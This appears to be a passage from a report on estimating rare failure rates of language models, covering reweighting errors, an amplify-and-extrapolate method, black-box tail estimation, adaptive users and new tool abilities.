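Reweighting can give a badly wrong estimate if the altered model makes only some kinds of failure common. Suppose that the one-in-10,000 rate above consists of two equally common kinds of harmful reply. The altered model gives the first kind 20% of the time, but the second only once in 10,000 replies. In about 95% of tests, the 500 replies will include none of the second kind, and the estimate will be about half the true rate. In the other 5%, a single reply of the second kind will make the estimate about ten times too high. The estimates average out to the true rate over many tests, but an evaluator usually runs only one test.

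Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, found large errors of this sort when models wrote whole functions, which can fail in several ways. Their alternative starts with two versions of a model, one from before and one from after training that makes a failure rarer. They reverse and exaggerate the effect of that training until the failure is common, measure its rate there, and use the token probabilities of the failed replies to estimate how fast the rate falls as this change is undone. In 37 of 41 cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. About 1,000 labelled replies were enough to estimate rates as low as one in 100,000, where direct measurement can take hundreds of thousands. The method assumes that the logarithm of the rate keeps falling at the same pace, so, like other extrapolations,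 it can be wrong if the trend changes outside the measured range.

These methods are hard to use from outside a company because they require token probabilities or the model's weights. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only prompts and replies. The researchers find the most extreme replies, generate new prompts that produce replies at least as extreme, and repeat. If each of three rounds keeps the most extreme tenth, the final group represents 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of the original prompts. They used this method to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 write excessively long replies. But their prompts are random strings of tokens, and they warn that the results don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

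### Users who adapt and tools that are new

Some users try to cause failures. If a harmful reply has a one in 10,000 chance, a person who asks 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting it at least once. Someone who finds a wording that works can also share it, and a prompt that was one in 10 million may then become common. Importance sampling can correct for this change only if the evaluator knows how often people will use the new wording. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and they leave adaptive users for future work.

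Old conversations can't be used to estimate how often a model will fail when using a new ability. If a model can make payments for the first time, for example, they contain no payments for it to misdirect. Williams and colleagues accept that even oversampling risky conversations would not be enough in such cases, and they recommend other tests as well. A developer can invent situations that involve payments to see what the model might do, but this doesn't measure how often users will cause it to happen. Releasing the tool to a few users first would supply real conversations, but even 30,000 conversations without a failure would only show that the failure rate among those users is below about one in 10,000.
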